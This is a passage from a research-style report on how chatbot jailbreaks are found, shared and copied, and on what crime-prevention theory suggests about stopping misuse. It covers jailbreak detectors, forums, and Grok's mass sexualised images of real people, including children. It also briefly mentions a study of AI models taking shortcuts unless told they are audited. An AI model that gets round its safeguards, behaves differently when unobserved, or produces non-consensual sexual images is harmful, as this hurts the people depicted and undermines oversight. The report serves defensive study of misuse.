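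Repeated text is a realistic assumption for people who copy an attack, but much less so for people who discover one. When Piet and colleagues tried the detector on two types of automated attack that were missing from its training data, it caught only 14 per cent of the attacks that produced harmful answers for one type and 10 per cent for the other.

A second method did better on these, catching 79 and 51 per cent. After a harmful answer, one model separates the reusable part of the user's prompt from the specific request, and the system tries that part with ten other harmful requests. If it unlocks at least five kinds of harm, the system flags it as a jailbreak. This method was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the retrained detector. A company could use the retrained detector to catch the many people who paste known jailbreaks, and the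 slower second method to notice when a finder has come up with a new one.

### Why many copies fail

A publicly shared jailbreak doesn't necessarily work. Shen and colleagues noticed that comments under shared jailbreaks often turned into discussions of whether the jailbreaks worked. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes the activity of the early years as noisy and unverified, and says the prompts often failed.

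In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks that people had shared between January and May 2025. They began with 312 usable prompts and discarded 114 as near-duplicates, a sign of how much people copy. They rewrote the remaining 198 in 71 ways and tried them on nine commercial models. About 2 per cent of the tests succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6 per cent on GPT-4.5 to 4.1 per cent on Claude 4 Sonnet. This average covers all the rewritten versions, so it doesn't measure how often pasting the original prompt works. In a further 45 per cent of tests, the model neither clearly refused nor fully complied.

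A jailbreak may also fail on a model other than the one its finder used. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7 per cent) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models tested. Another 215 hardly ever worked on any of them, and the rest were in between. A jailbreak reliable on one model carried over more often to models built from the same base.

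Some jailbreaks carry over from one company's chatbot to another's. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard found that a prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Most people who copy a jailbreak only need it to work on the chatbot they already use, which is often the one the finder used.

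Low average success rates are also less reassuring than they look because people who copy jailbreaks don't choose them at random. On a site with votes, jailbreaks that work rise above those that fail. Even if 98 of 100 posted jailbreaks are useless, a visitor who lacks the skill or patience to test them all may still find a working one within a few minutes by starting at the top.

### Who shares now, and what they get for it

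By 2025 the sharing had spread over more platforms. Of the 198 prompts that Gasmi and colleagues kept, 43 per cent came from Discord, 31 per cent from Reddit, 18 per cent from the code-hosting site GitHub and 8 per cent from security forums. These shares depend on where the researchers looked. The three Reddit forums they name don't include the main one for jailbreaks. They also monitored X, but the four shares add up to 100 per cent, which leaves none for X. The paper includes a diagram of a hypothetical jailbreak spreading from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and X, and finally to a mainstream audience on Reddit. The researchers did not track any real jailbreak along that path.

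In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence organisation Open Measures, describes a "division of labor" between platforms. He says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X, although he calls the part about X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". Open Measures studies cybercrime, so its findings lean towards people with something to sell. So does ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, which found talk of alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's newest models on hidden forums around the models' release in June 2026. These alleged jailbreaks may be working methods, exaggerations or scams.

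Many people who openly publish jailbreaks want attention more than money. Albert's newsletter had several thousand followers by April 2023, two months after it began. A few people have become well known under pseudonyms, and Pliny the Liberator, who posts on X, is probably the most prominent. Each new model gives them more to publish. An audience is a reason to publish first and in public, whereas the Discord users behind "Anarchy" wanted to keep their jailbreaks private. The two norms have coexisted since at least 2023.

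Reputation can't explain all of the sharing, however. The best evidence on how newcomers learn from experienced members comes from 4chan threads where people make fake sexual images of real people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analyses 282,154 comments posted in these threads between June and November 2025. The people posting are not curious users, and many of them run their own open-weight models instead of jailbreaking a public chatbot. But their forum is public, and they also need to teach beginners a skill.

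Medeiros and colleagues use the term "educators" for people who share tools and guides or answer technical questions. Educators wrote only 1.3 per cent of the posts, and nine in ten of those posts were anonymous, so their writers gained no lasting reputation from them. Among the few members who used a name, 71 began making images after taking part in some other way, and 40 of those had interacted with an educator before they began. This doesn't prove that the teaching made the difference, because the same figure is missing for members who never started.

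Members of these threads answered only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image, or about 0.4 per cent, with an image or other material. Help with making images yourself was easier to get, partly because members reposted links to the same guides each time a new thread began. A guide only has to be written once to help any number of beginners, whereas each image takes someone's time. If jailbreak forums work in the same way, removing a popular guide could matter more than removing an ordinary post.

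### Reddit closes its largest jailbreak forum

The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. It had over 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The notice that replaced it cited Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. WIRED also reported the ban, and passages from its article in Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* give a similar membership figure and the same "don't break the site" rule.

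The reason for the ban is less clear. PiunikaWeb passes on speculation that jailbreak prompts might have interfered with Reddit's deals to sell data to AI companies. WIRED had found, as The Star (2025) summarises it, that the forum had become a hub for swapping ways to make Google's Gemini model change the clothing of people in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for her to be shown in a bikini, and another replied with the fake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED pointed them out, citing its rule against intimate images made without consent. The ban notice cited a different rule, and neither account establishes that these posts led to the ban.

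Other platforms were also tightening their rules. PiunikaWeb reports that new terms on X, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, would forbid jailbreaking meant to override safety controls and allow the company to close offenders' accounts. Some of the best-known finders publish on X, so strict enforcement could change how they work. But written rules may have little effect. Members of the 4chan threads complained that moderators left up links to private groups for hours despite a ban on such links.

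On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb wrote that displaced members of the 229,000-member Reddit community were filling up Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It gave no numbers, and there had been little time to count anyone. Bitsight, the security company Stevens works for, found jailbreak activity in Telegram channels and direct messages, on forums and on GitHub between July 2025 and July 2026, but that doesn't show that any of it had moved there from Reddit.

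The 4chan study offers a partial comparison. In May 2025 Civitai, a site that hosts image models, removed models made to imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which they describe as possible displacement. Their data begin on 9 June, so the rise can't be compared with the level before the removal. The study gives more suggestive evidence that the members who already knew about private channels were the most committed ones. Longtime members wrote 8 per cent of the posts but made a third of the mentions of Session, an encrypted messaging app, and some explained that they took more extreme material there to lower their legal risk.

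If the same holds for jailbreaks, closing a large public forum would mainly cut off occasional visitors, while regulars would follow each other elsewhere. That would still help against opportunistic misuse, because the angry resident searches for a minute and won't apply to join a private group. But developers would also have less public discussion to monitor. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

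### Private groups, failures and silent readers

Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and chose six from the 20 with the most members, which excluded small or closed groups. Even in these large servers, they found people trying to keep jailbreaks from spreading. Groups that succeeded completely would not appear in this research, so the usual path from Reddit or Discord to a website may be typical only of jailbreaks that someone was willing to publish.

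Failed attempts are also missing from public posts. People post a jailbreak when they think it works, and the many who try and fail post nothing. People who find a jailbreak and tell nobody are missing as well. It is therefore impossible to say what share of discoveries spread, or how many people search for a jailbreak and give up.

The largest gap concerns people who read without posting. Shen and colleagues found that 183 accounts had shared jailbreaks on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, out of roughly 13,500 members. Even allowing for prompts the search missed, that is little more than one member in a hundred, and people can read a public forum without joining it. Some of the other members copied jailbreaks, some were curious about the technology, and others probably joined and forgot about it. Votes don't show how many people copied a jailbreak, since a person can use one without voting for it or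 vote for one because it is funny. A chatbot company could count copiers directly by looking for the same text arriving from many accounts, but Piet and colleagues didn't have those records.

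## What do theories of crime opportunity explain here, and where do they fail?

Nobody has counted the people who copy jailbreaks, but criminologists have spent about fifty years studying people who behave in a similar way, breaking a rule when it is easy and not bothering when it isn't. Their theories give a good account of why a small obstacle might put many such people off, and they come with a long list of obstacles to consider. They fit a chatbot less well when somebody tries to say what the target is, who is guarding it and who gets hurt, because a private chat often has no bystander, no victim and no crime. (Criminologists call the people they study "offenders". Most curious users have broken no law, so here the word belongs to the theories and not to the users.)

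### Routine activity theory

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States rose through much of the 1960s while the country grew richer, the opposite of what many sociological theories predicted. They looked at how people spent their days. More women were going out to work, so more homes stood empty in the daytime, and household goods such as televisions had become lighter and easier to carry away. Burglary could therefore rise without any increase in the number of people who wanted to steal.

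In the theory's best-known form, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same time and place. A guardian is a person or device whose presence discourages the offence. The College of Policing (2022), which sets standards for police in England and Wales, gives security guards as an example, but a neighbour who is at home often serves as one too. Cohen and Felson were describing crimes in which the offender has direct contact with a person or an object.

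Routine activity theory takes the offender's motive as given, which makes it useful for thinking about a crowd. If fake pictures of local politicians became common after a new image generator opened, a routine activity theorist would first ask what had become easier to do, and only then whether people had become more malicious.

Guardians seem to make a large difference to minor mischief. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter from a textbook on crime prevention, describes a study of vandalism on buses in Manchester. On buses with a driver but no conductor, the upper deck had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower deck. The researchers concluded that differences between passengers on the two decks couldn't explain a gap that large. What curious users do is probably closer to scratching a seat on an unwatched upper deck than to burglary.

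### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention turns this way of thinking into practical advice. Its main architect, the criminologist Ronald Clarke, set out to reduce specific crimes by changing the immediate setting rather than the people in it.

Under his 1997 definition, measures must target a highly specific form of crime, change the immediate environment in as systematic and permanent a way as possible, and make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders. The 1983 version, which Evidence-Based Policing App's *Refresher* quotes, covered only opportunities and perceived risks, so rewards and excuses came later.

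The textbook chapter gives the example of thieves who take whole racks of expensive clothes. "Shoplifting" is too broad a problem to work on, but a shop can act against this kind of theft. It can alternate the direction of the hangers so that nobody can lift off an armful at once, and it can attach tags that stain the clothes when forced off. Theft remains possible, but the measures succeed if enough thieves decide it isn't worth the trouble. For an image generator, "misuse" is similarly too broad, while fake arrest photographs of real people are a problem of about the right size.

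Clarke's approach depends on a theory of decision-making he developed with Derek Cornish, which the textbook chapter describes as a very weak version of rational choice. Cornish and Clarke assume only that people act for a purpose, take some account of effort, risk and reward, and could have done otherwise. Offenders needn't weigh every option. Their purpose can be anything, including thrills, so the theory also covers people who act out of curiosity or for fun.

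In simplified form, a person makes an attempt when B > E + R, where B is the reward they expect, E is the effort and R is the weight they give to the risk. Suppose that 1,000 people would like the fake picture of the mayor, that none of them sees any risk, and that the most time they would spend on it is spread evenly between zero and ten minutes. If the picture takes one minute to make, 900 of them will try. If it takes three, 700 will. The 200 who drop out haven't changed their minds about the mayor, but they never cared very much about getting the picture. These invented numbers illustrate why small obstacles should reduce opportunistic misuse but not determined misuse.

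E and R are the person's expectations, which may be wrong. By 1997 Clarke had changed the heading "increasing the effort" to "increasing perceived effort" for this reason. A classifier that nobody knows about can block an attempt, but it can't discourage anyone from making the first one.

Felson and Clarke later went further in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998), a report for the British Home Office, arguing that opportunities also contribute to the motive for crime. If so, an easy jailbreak would help people who already wanted to misuse a model and also lead some people to misuse it who had not wanted to before.

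### When British gas lost its poison

The classic evidence for the power of opportunity concerns suicide. In the early 1960s, the gas used in British homes contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed for reasons unrelated to suicide prevention. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

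Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290, and the total fell by 2,021. If everyone had turned to another method, the total would have stayed roughly the same. Some people may have done so, but most apparently didn't.

Something else could have reduced suicides over the same years, since this evidence comes from national trends and not an experiment. That is less likely because suicides were still increasing in most other European countries. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) also found that gas suicides fell markedly among men and women of all ages as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell.

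Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing one means can prevent suicide, which people don't decide on lightly, it should also be able to prevent crimes with weaker motives. Curious users have weaker motives still, which seems to strengthen the argument in their case. But the gas supply changed for nearly every household in the country, whereas a person refused by one chatbot can open another. (Whether people do so is the question of displacement.) Users can also get around a refusal by pasting in a paragraph from Reddit, while households had no comparable way to make the gas poisonous again.

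### Twenty-five techniques in five families

Clarke's 1992 list had twelve techniques in three groups, covering effort, risk and reward. By 1997 he had expanded it to sixteen and added a group for excuses. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, extended it to 25 and added a group for provocations, in reply to the criminologist Richard Wortley's argument that a setting can itself prompt people to offend.

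The table follows the one-page chart *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The AI examples illustrate what each family of techniques could mean for a public system, and most use the image generator.

| Family | The five techniques | An original example | An example from AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Steering locks in cars | A filter blocks the text of jailbreaks that people are already sharing |
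| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Identity cards for taxi drivers | Users must sign in to an account that the company can suspend |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Ink tags on clothes | Every realistic picture of a person carries a visible "made with AI" label |
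| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Efficient queues and polite service | A refusal gives its reason and offers a cartoon instead |
| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | A notice explains the ban on fake arrest photographs before a user makes a first picture of a real person |

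Some of the other techniques carry over directly. Shops use electronic tags to screen exits, and a classifier that checks a picture before the user sees it does a similar job. One of the original examples of discouraging imitation is censoring the details of how people commit a crime. Reddit did roughly that when it closed its jailbreak forum, whatever its reasons. Controlling drugs and alcohol has no obvious equivalent.

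In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019), Ife, Davies and colleagues make a similar translation for computer security. They treat passwords and firewalls as ways of hardening a target, and terms and conditions as equivalent to signs on a wall. They suggest that designers can use such frameworks to check for types of defence they have overlooked.

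AI companies use refusal training and classifiers mainly to raise the effort required, and account penalties and monitoring mainly to raise the risk. A usage policy removes an excuse if users read it. None of these measures is mainly meant to reduce provocation, although people who start testing a system because it refused them something are an important group among curious users.

A measure's place in the table is not evidence that it works. *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP)-C3 Cycle and Common Inventory of Cybersecurity Controls*, an Australian research project, starts from the complaint that nobody has matched current security controls to the techniques, which makes it hard to tell whether the controls reduce opportunities for crime.

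### Predatory, mundane and provoked offenders

Clarke's definition refers to "a wide range of offenders", and Cornish and Clarke describe three ideal types.

Predatory offenders arrive ready to commit a crime and use the setting to carry it out. They have few moral scruples, so only effort, risk and reward are likely to influence them. Burglars and robbers are the usual examples, and early research on situational prevention mostly focused on such people.

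Mundane offenders are mostly law-abiding people who occasionally break minor rules, for example by speeding, inflating their expenses or pretending to forget to return library books. Many of these acts are arguably not crimes. Mundane offenders have scruples and need an excuse to ignore them, so a clear rule or a reminder may change their minds, even at the last moment.

Provoked offenders had no plan to offend until frustration, pressure from friends or something else in the setting prompted them. Cornish and Clarke doubt that this often happens to people with no prior motive. They think provocations are most powerful in places such as prisons, where people can't get away from them, or when they involve something central to a person's life.

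A curious user most resembles the mundane offender. The woman who wanted the mayor's picture for a joke would probably have said that the rule wasn't meant for jokes, and she stopped after two attempts. She committed no offence, so the resemblance is only in how she decided. Criminologists call an offender's claim that the act did no harm neutralisation, a way of quieting one's conscience. That term may not fit a chatbot user who says the same about a gory scene in a novel, because the claim may be true.

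Curious users also somewhat resemble the provoked offender, since many only start pushing after a refusal. But anyone can close a chat window, and Cornish and Clarke would expect a single refusal to have little effect on someone who didn't much care about the answer. The campaign worker is the closest to a predator. The angry resident looks like a mundane offender with a grievance. The hobbyist who spends weeks on a jailbreak is hard to place, because hobbyists seek out the challenge as a predator would, but many of them don't want anything harmful from it.

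Cornish and Clarke also warn against using "opportunistic" to name a type of offender, because predators take opportunities too and a crime that looks impulsive may follow a decision the observer never saw. The chat logs partly support this, since people who used a full jailbreak to get a story usually began the conversation with it.

Their practical advice is to design for the predator by default, since measures that affect a committed burglar should also put off an amateur. This assumes that predators and amateurs commit the same crimes, so AI developers who follow it and leave curious users out of the threat model may not be protected against them. Published threat models for AI mostly describe people who want weapons or serious cyberattacks, and a classifier that stops them may not stop someone from making a fake arrest photograph. The advice works better within a single type of harm.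 The campaign worker and the angry resident want the same picture, so a safeguard that always stops the campaign worker would also stop the resident. A safeguard that only delays the campaign worker by a few days may still be enough to stop the resident, who gives up after a minute.

Situational prevention is meant for what Cornish and Clarke call an "unidentified offender", so a designer doesn't have to know who is dangerous. This feature suits chatbots particularly well, because a company that sees only the words of a first request doesn't know whether the user is dangerous.

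### The crime harvest

Companies often think about misuse only after it has happened. In *Future Imperfect*, from the winter of 2001–02, Paul Ekblom, then a Home Office researcher, described how this usually unfolds. A company designs a new product, such as the mobile phone, without considering crime. A "crime harvest" follows, a phrase Ekblom takes from the criminologist Ken Pease. The company then tries to add security to a product that people already own, or makes up for the lack of it with inconvenient procedures.

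One of Ekblom's examples is much like a jailbreak. A satellite television company starts losing a great deal of money and discovers that a maths student has cracked its security code and put the method on the internet. The student found the method, but most of the losses presumably came from people who copied it. Ekblom calls people like the student "crime promoters", meaning people who make crime easier by supplying information or tools, whether deliberately or carelessly. Crime promoters are central to how jailbreaks spread, but Cohen and Felson's three elements don't include them.

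Ekblom thinks the worst policy is to wait for a wave of crime before responding. He thinks it is better to watch for new tricks and spread the alert quickly, and best to anticipate them. He urges designers to "think thief", and mentions a laboratory where British insurers attacked new cars to test their security. AI developers do something similar when they pay people to attack a model before its release.

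The harvest therefore only partly fits AI. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections in place when it released Claude Opus 4, so it had evidently considered misuse, at least for the weapons it had in mind. The company also added a classifier to Fable 5 after a bypass, accepting more false positives, and that response fits the harvest's last stage better.

Software also makes the last stage much faster. All new cars in England had steering locks from January 1971, but older cars still made up 95 per cent of those that thieves and joyriders took in London in 1973. A developer can update a hosted chatbot for every user overnight. Open-weight models are more like the old cars, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

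### Target, guardian and victim

In routine activity theory, a crime requires a target, and misuse of a chatbot can have several possible targets. Suppose an angry resident uses an image generator to make a false picture of the mayor. The generator could be the target, because the resident has to get past its safeguards. But the mayor, who isn't there, will suffer if the neighbours believe the picture. Cohen and Felson's theory was about direct contact between offender and target, and it assumed that what the offender acts on is also what somebody wants to protect.

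The victim varies with the request. It could be the mayor, the neighbours who are deceived, or the company if a screenshot embarrasses it. If an adult gets a chatbot to write an erotic story about fictional adults and reads it alone, there may be no victim.

The guardian is just as hard to identify. On a bus it might be the conductor, and on a forum Ife and colleagues point to members who flag bad content. In a private chat no one else is present, so the nearest thing to a guardian is a classifier or the model itself. The model can therefore be the tool, the target and the guardian at once.

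Recent criminology has given the AI model a fourth role, that of potential offender. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether an AI takes fewer shortcuts when told that a human auditor reviews every file change. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) invites criminologists to study groups of AI agents. Neither paper is about what users do, though both use the language of crime prevention.

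In the theory, guardians are either capable or absent, but AI safeguards fall somewhere in between. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Designers would do better to ask how often a safeguard stops a given kind of attempt.

A designer can clear up much of the confusion about roles by dividing the misuse into steps, a sequence Cornish calls a crime script. His script for taking a car for a joyride has nine steps, from gathering tools to leaving the car park, and the joyrider can fail at any of them. The angry resident's script might begin with the refusal and continue with the search for a jailbreak, the pasted prompt, the finished picture and the post to the neighbourhood group. The company that runs the generator controls only the middle of this script. While the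 resident is using the generator, the safeguards are both his obstacle and the guardian. Once he posts the picture, the neighbours become the target and the group's moderators become the guardians.

### Free attempts and changing software

A burglar who tries a locked door risks being seen and has to walk to the next house, whereas a chatbot user can try again in seconds. In rational-choice terms, another attempt is worthwhile if p × B > c, where p is the chance that it works, B is the value of success and c is the effort and risk of trying. Somebody who would spend ten minutes to get a joke picture, and who thinks each attempt has a one in fifty chance of working, should be willing to spend up to twelve seconds on the next one, which is longer than it takes to paste the same prompt again.

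This predicts more persistence than Kireyev found in the chat logs. People get bored, or lower their estimate of p after each failure. A theory built around the effort each attempt takes explains little about boredom, which may end most casual attempts.

Effort poses another problem for the theory because some of the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed enjoyed the difficulty itself. For them, a harder safeguard raises B as well as E, and the theory can't predict which will rise more. Cornish and Clarke deliberately leave people's tastes unexplained, but this taste determines whether the first family in the table helps or backfires.

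A chatbot sometimes answers a prompt it refused the first time, whereas a locked door stays locked when a burglar tries the handle again. An opportunity in a chatbot is therefore better described as a probability than as present or absent.

The owner can also change that probability for everybody at once. Clarke wanted changes to be as permanent as possible, but few changes to a chatbot are. A new model may bring back an old weakness or answer requests that the last one refused. Ife and colleagues propose the "cyberplace", which has a location, a state and a function. On a natural reading, the same chatbot with a classifier switched off would be the same location in a different state, and so a different setting for crime. This is a useful correction to studies that treat "ChatGPT" as a single setting from one year to the next.

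### When there is no crime to prevent

Much of what curious users do is legal, and some of it doesn't break the company's rules. The techniques can still apply, because they don't depend on a law against the behaviour. Cornish and Clarke's own examples of mundane offending include behaviour that is antisocial but hardly criminal, such as littering, and the best-known evidence for the approach concerns suicide.

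Theories of crime opportunity depend on knowing what to prevent, which is harder with a chatbot. A car thief has either taken the car or hasn't, but a company running an image generator could count attempts to get round a refusal, successful jailbreaks, forbidden pictures, or pictures posted to deceive people. A measure could improve one of these figures without affecting the others. If refusals discouraged everyone from rewording requests, attempts would fall, but people whose legitimate requests the model had misunderstood would also give up. Shops can make it harder to grab an armful of clothes from a rack without causing this problem, because honest customers rarely need to take that many at once.

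### Is routine activity theory a truism?

Mike Sutton, a criminologist at Nottingham Trent University, thinks the three-part version of the theory explains nothing. In *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme* (2018), he points out that nobody can know for certain before a crime that the target is suitable and that no capable guardian will appear. A burglar may think a house is empty and find the owner at home. The three elements are guaranteed only once the crime has succeeded, so calling them the cause amounts to saying that the crime happened because nothing stopped it. The model can't account for failed attempts, and it leaves out what offenders and guardians perceive.

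Sutton lists 100 publications, one of them his own, that present the three elements as a cause of crime. He stopped collecting at 100, so the list shows that the idea is common but not how common. He also offers an improved model, which he concedes is a truism too.

His complaint is especially relevant to chatbots, where failed attempts make up much of the evidence. If a researcher calls a classifier "capable" whenever it blocks a request and "incapable" whenever it doesn't, the theory will fit every recorded conversation but won't help anyone decide whether to install the classifier.

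The best reply is to define each element in advance and make a prediction that could turn out wrong. The Manchester researchers could tell which buses had conductors without looking at the damage, and chemists could measure the carbon monoxide in the gas without counting deaths. A company could likewise switch on a classifier for a random half of its users and see whether fewer of them get the forbidden picture. The wider theory also makes predictions that could well be wrong. In a summary that Sutton himself quotes, Wikström explains that it links changes in a society's daily routines to changes in its crime rate.

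Under this reply, the theory remains a source of questions to test, but its three elements no longer count as an explanation by themselves. Sutton's point also stands, because the triangle of offender, target and guardian still leaves perception out. Clarke's later wording refers to perceived effort and risk, but it comes from situational prevention.

### Direct applications to AI

Few criminologists have applied these ideas to people who misuse AI, and those who have are mostly interested in serious crime. Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, argues that researchers, police and governments have only reacted to new kinds of crime and should look for opportunities for crime in advance. His subjects include crimes involving AI. Ekblom made much the same argument two decades earlier.

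Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Unintentional Consequences*, study the use of generative AI for cybercrime through its "affordances", the actions a tool makes possible for its user. This concept is close to opportunity, but cybercriminals differ greatly from curious users. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, combine criminology with criminal law and mainly propose better-connected legislation, which would do little about legal conduct. *The New Actor*, a 2025 review, finds that AI-enabled crime still fits existing frameworks but that the theories need to adapt.

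University students who cheat are the closest match to ordinary users. *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks* (Birks and Clare, 2023) applies the 25 techniques to students who hand in chatbot-written work. Research on older forms of cheating suggests that most students cheat in some way at some time, that most of this cheating is minor, and that it is more common in unsupervised work. On this evidence, these students seem very similar to mundane offenders.

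Birks and Clare have suggestions for all five families. To raise the risk of getting caught, a university could compare each student's supervised and unsupervised marks and ask for an oral defence where the gap is unusually large. It could also keep old essays and run new detectors over them, as the Olympic authorities store athletes' samples to retest when better methods exist. It might call graduates back to defend their work. Birks and Clare don't want anyone to treat a detector's result as proof. One detector apparently classified the US Constitution as written by AI. They recommend practice examples and better training to reduce provocation, and clear rules and a declaration of honesty before each submission to remove excuses.

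These are proposals, and Birks and Clare ask other researchers to test them. They also ask whether AI will lead more students to cheat or whether the same students will change their methods. They are confident because situational prevention has worked, in their words, "across all crime types". That claim is sweeping, and success against burglary or car theft is weak evidence that the approach would reduce cheating on essays.

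A chatbot company would have trouble copying some of the measures, because it may know only a user's email address, while a university knows its students by name, can summon them to an interview and can withhold a degree. However, the student usually doesn't need a jailbreak, because the chatbot is supposed to write essays. The university can't change the chatbot, so it has to act when the student hands in the work. Similarly, the moderators of the neighbourhood group can't control what the image generator makes, but they can decide what happens when somebody posts the picture of the mayor.

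## What happens in the first days after a public release?

Someone who generates a picture of a mayor must still post it to a neighbourhood group, where moderators can take it down. In December 2025 the social network X combined the two steps. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask the chatbot Grok to alter it, and have the result appear publicly in the same thread. By 8 January Grok's account had posted more than four million pictures, a large share of them sexualised.

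A public release gives many people a new tool at once, so it is the closest available thing to an experiment on casual users. Releases are easiest to compare by what became easy to do, who did it, how quickly they did it, and what the company changed.

### Tay and ChatGPT

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, users were getting offensive remarks out of a large company's official account, in some cases by simply telling Tay to repeat a sentence. Microsoft took the chatbot offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some people may well have coordinated, but joining in took no skill, and everyone on Twitter could read the results and try to outdo them.

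Jailbreaking spread more slowly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Conversations were private, so other people learned of a trick only when somebody posted it. Enthusiasts were jailbreaking ChatGPT by December, but the earliest large cluster of shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues traced appeared on Reddit nearly six weeks after the release. OpenAI left ChatGPT online and kept changing the model, which is now the usual response.

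### What Grok made easy

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the steps once needed to publish a fake sexual picture of a real person. Someone had to find a tool, get a photograph, generate the picture in private, and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply, because the tool was part of the site, the photograph was usually already there, and the tool's answer was itself a post. In crime-script terms, X had removed most of the steps at which a person might give up.

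Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that Grok's image features were free at first, with daily limits.

Grok users mostly didn't need a jailbreak. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that simple, direct requests worked. Grok at first had hardly any limits to test, so it is an odd case for studying people who test limits but a very good one for studying opportunistic misuse. Some of the people involved were presumably joking or curious, but a sexualised picture of a real woman made without her consent can harm her whatever the motive.

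Users were asking Grok to undress people in images before the practice became widely known. AI Forensics reports that xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, introduced a mode for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and that requests on X to undress people increased through December. On 28 December, Grok's account posted a message acknowledging that Grok had generated a sexualised image of two young girls.

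On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok's account posted on X, using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on the platform. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

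Musk's post probably does a lot to explain the timing. But it came in a holiday week, and people could learn about the feature from any thread where it was used, since both the request and the resulting picture were visible. The counts aren't enough to separate these causes.

### Counting the sexualised pictures

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

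The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to a total of about 4.6 million images, that share gives about three million sexualised images.

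A random sample of 20,000 estimates a percentage to within about one point, so chance can't explain the gap between 41 and 65. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and it treated any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexual. Neither team could tell who had consented, so a picture would count even if a woman had asked for it of herself in a swimsuit. The counts would also leave out pictures that humiliated someone who was fully dressed.

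The figure for children is much less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could add further error. Either end of that range is appalling. Some later accounts treat 23,000 as a minimum, though the true number could be lower. For example, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000.

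The earliest sample comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted between 25 December and 1 January and had one of Google's Gemini models describe them. Of these, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. However, the busiest two days of that period came after Musk's post and may dominate the sample.

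### Who asked for them

Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, a little over two each on average, so the activity appears to have been spread across many people. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 95 per cent were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's original post. Public figures appeared in only 6 per cent of the images, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Fewer than a third of requesters' profile pictures showed a face, and 83 per cent of the requesters whose pictures did appeared to be men.

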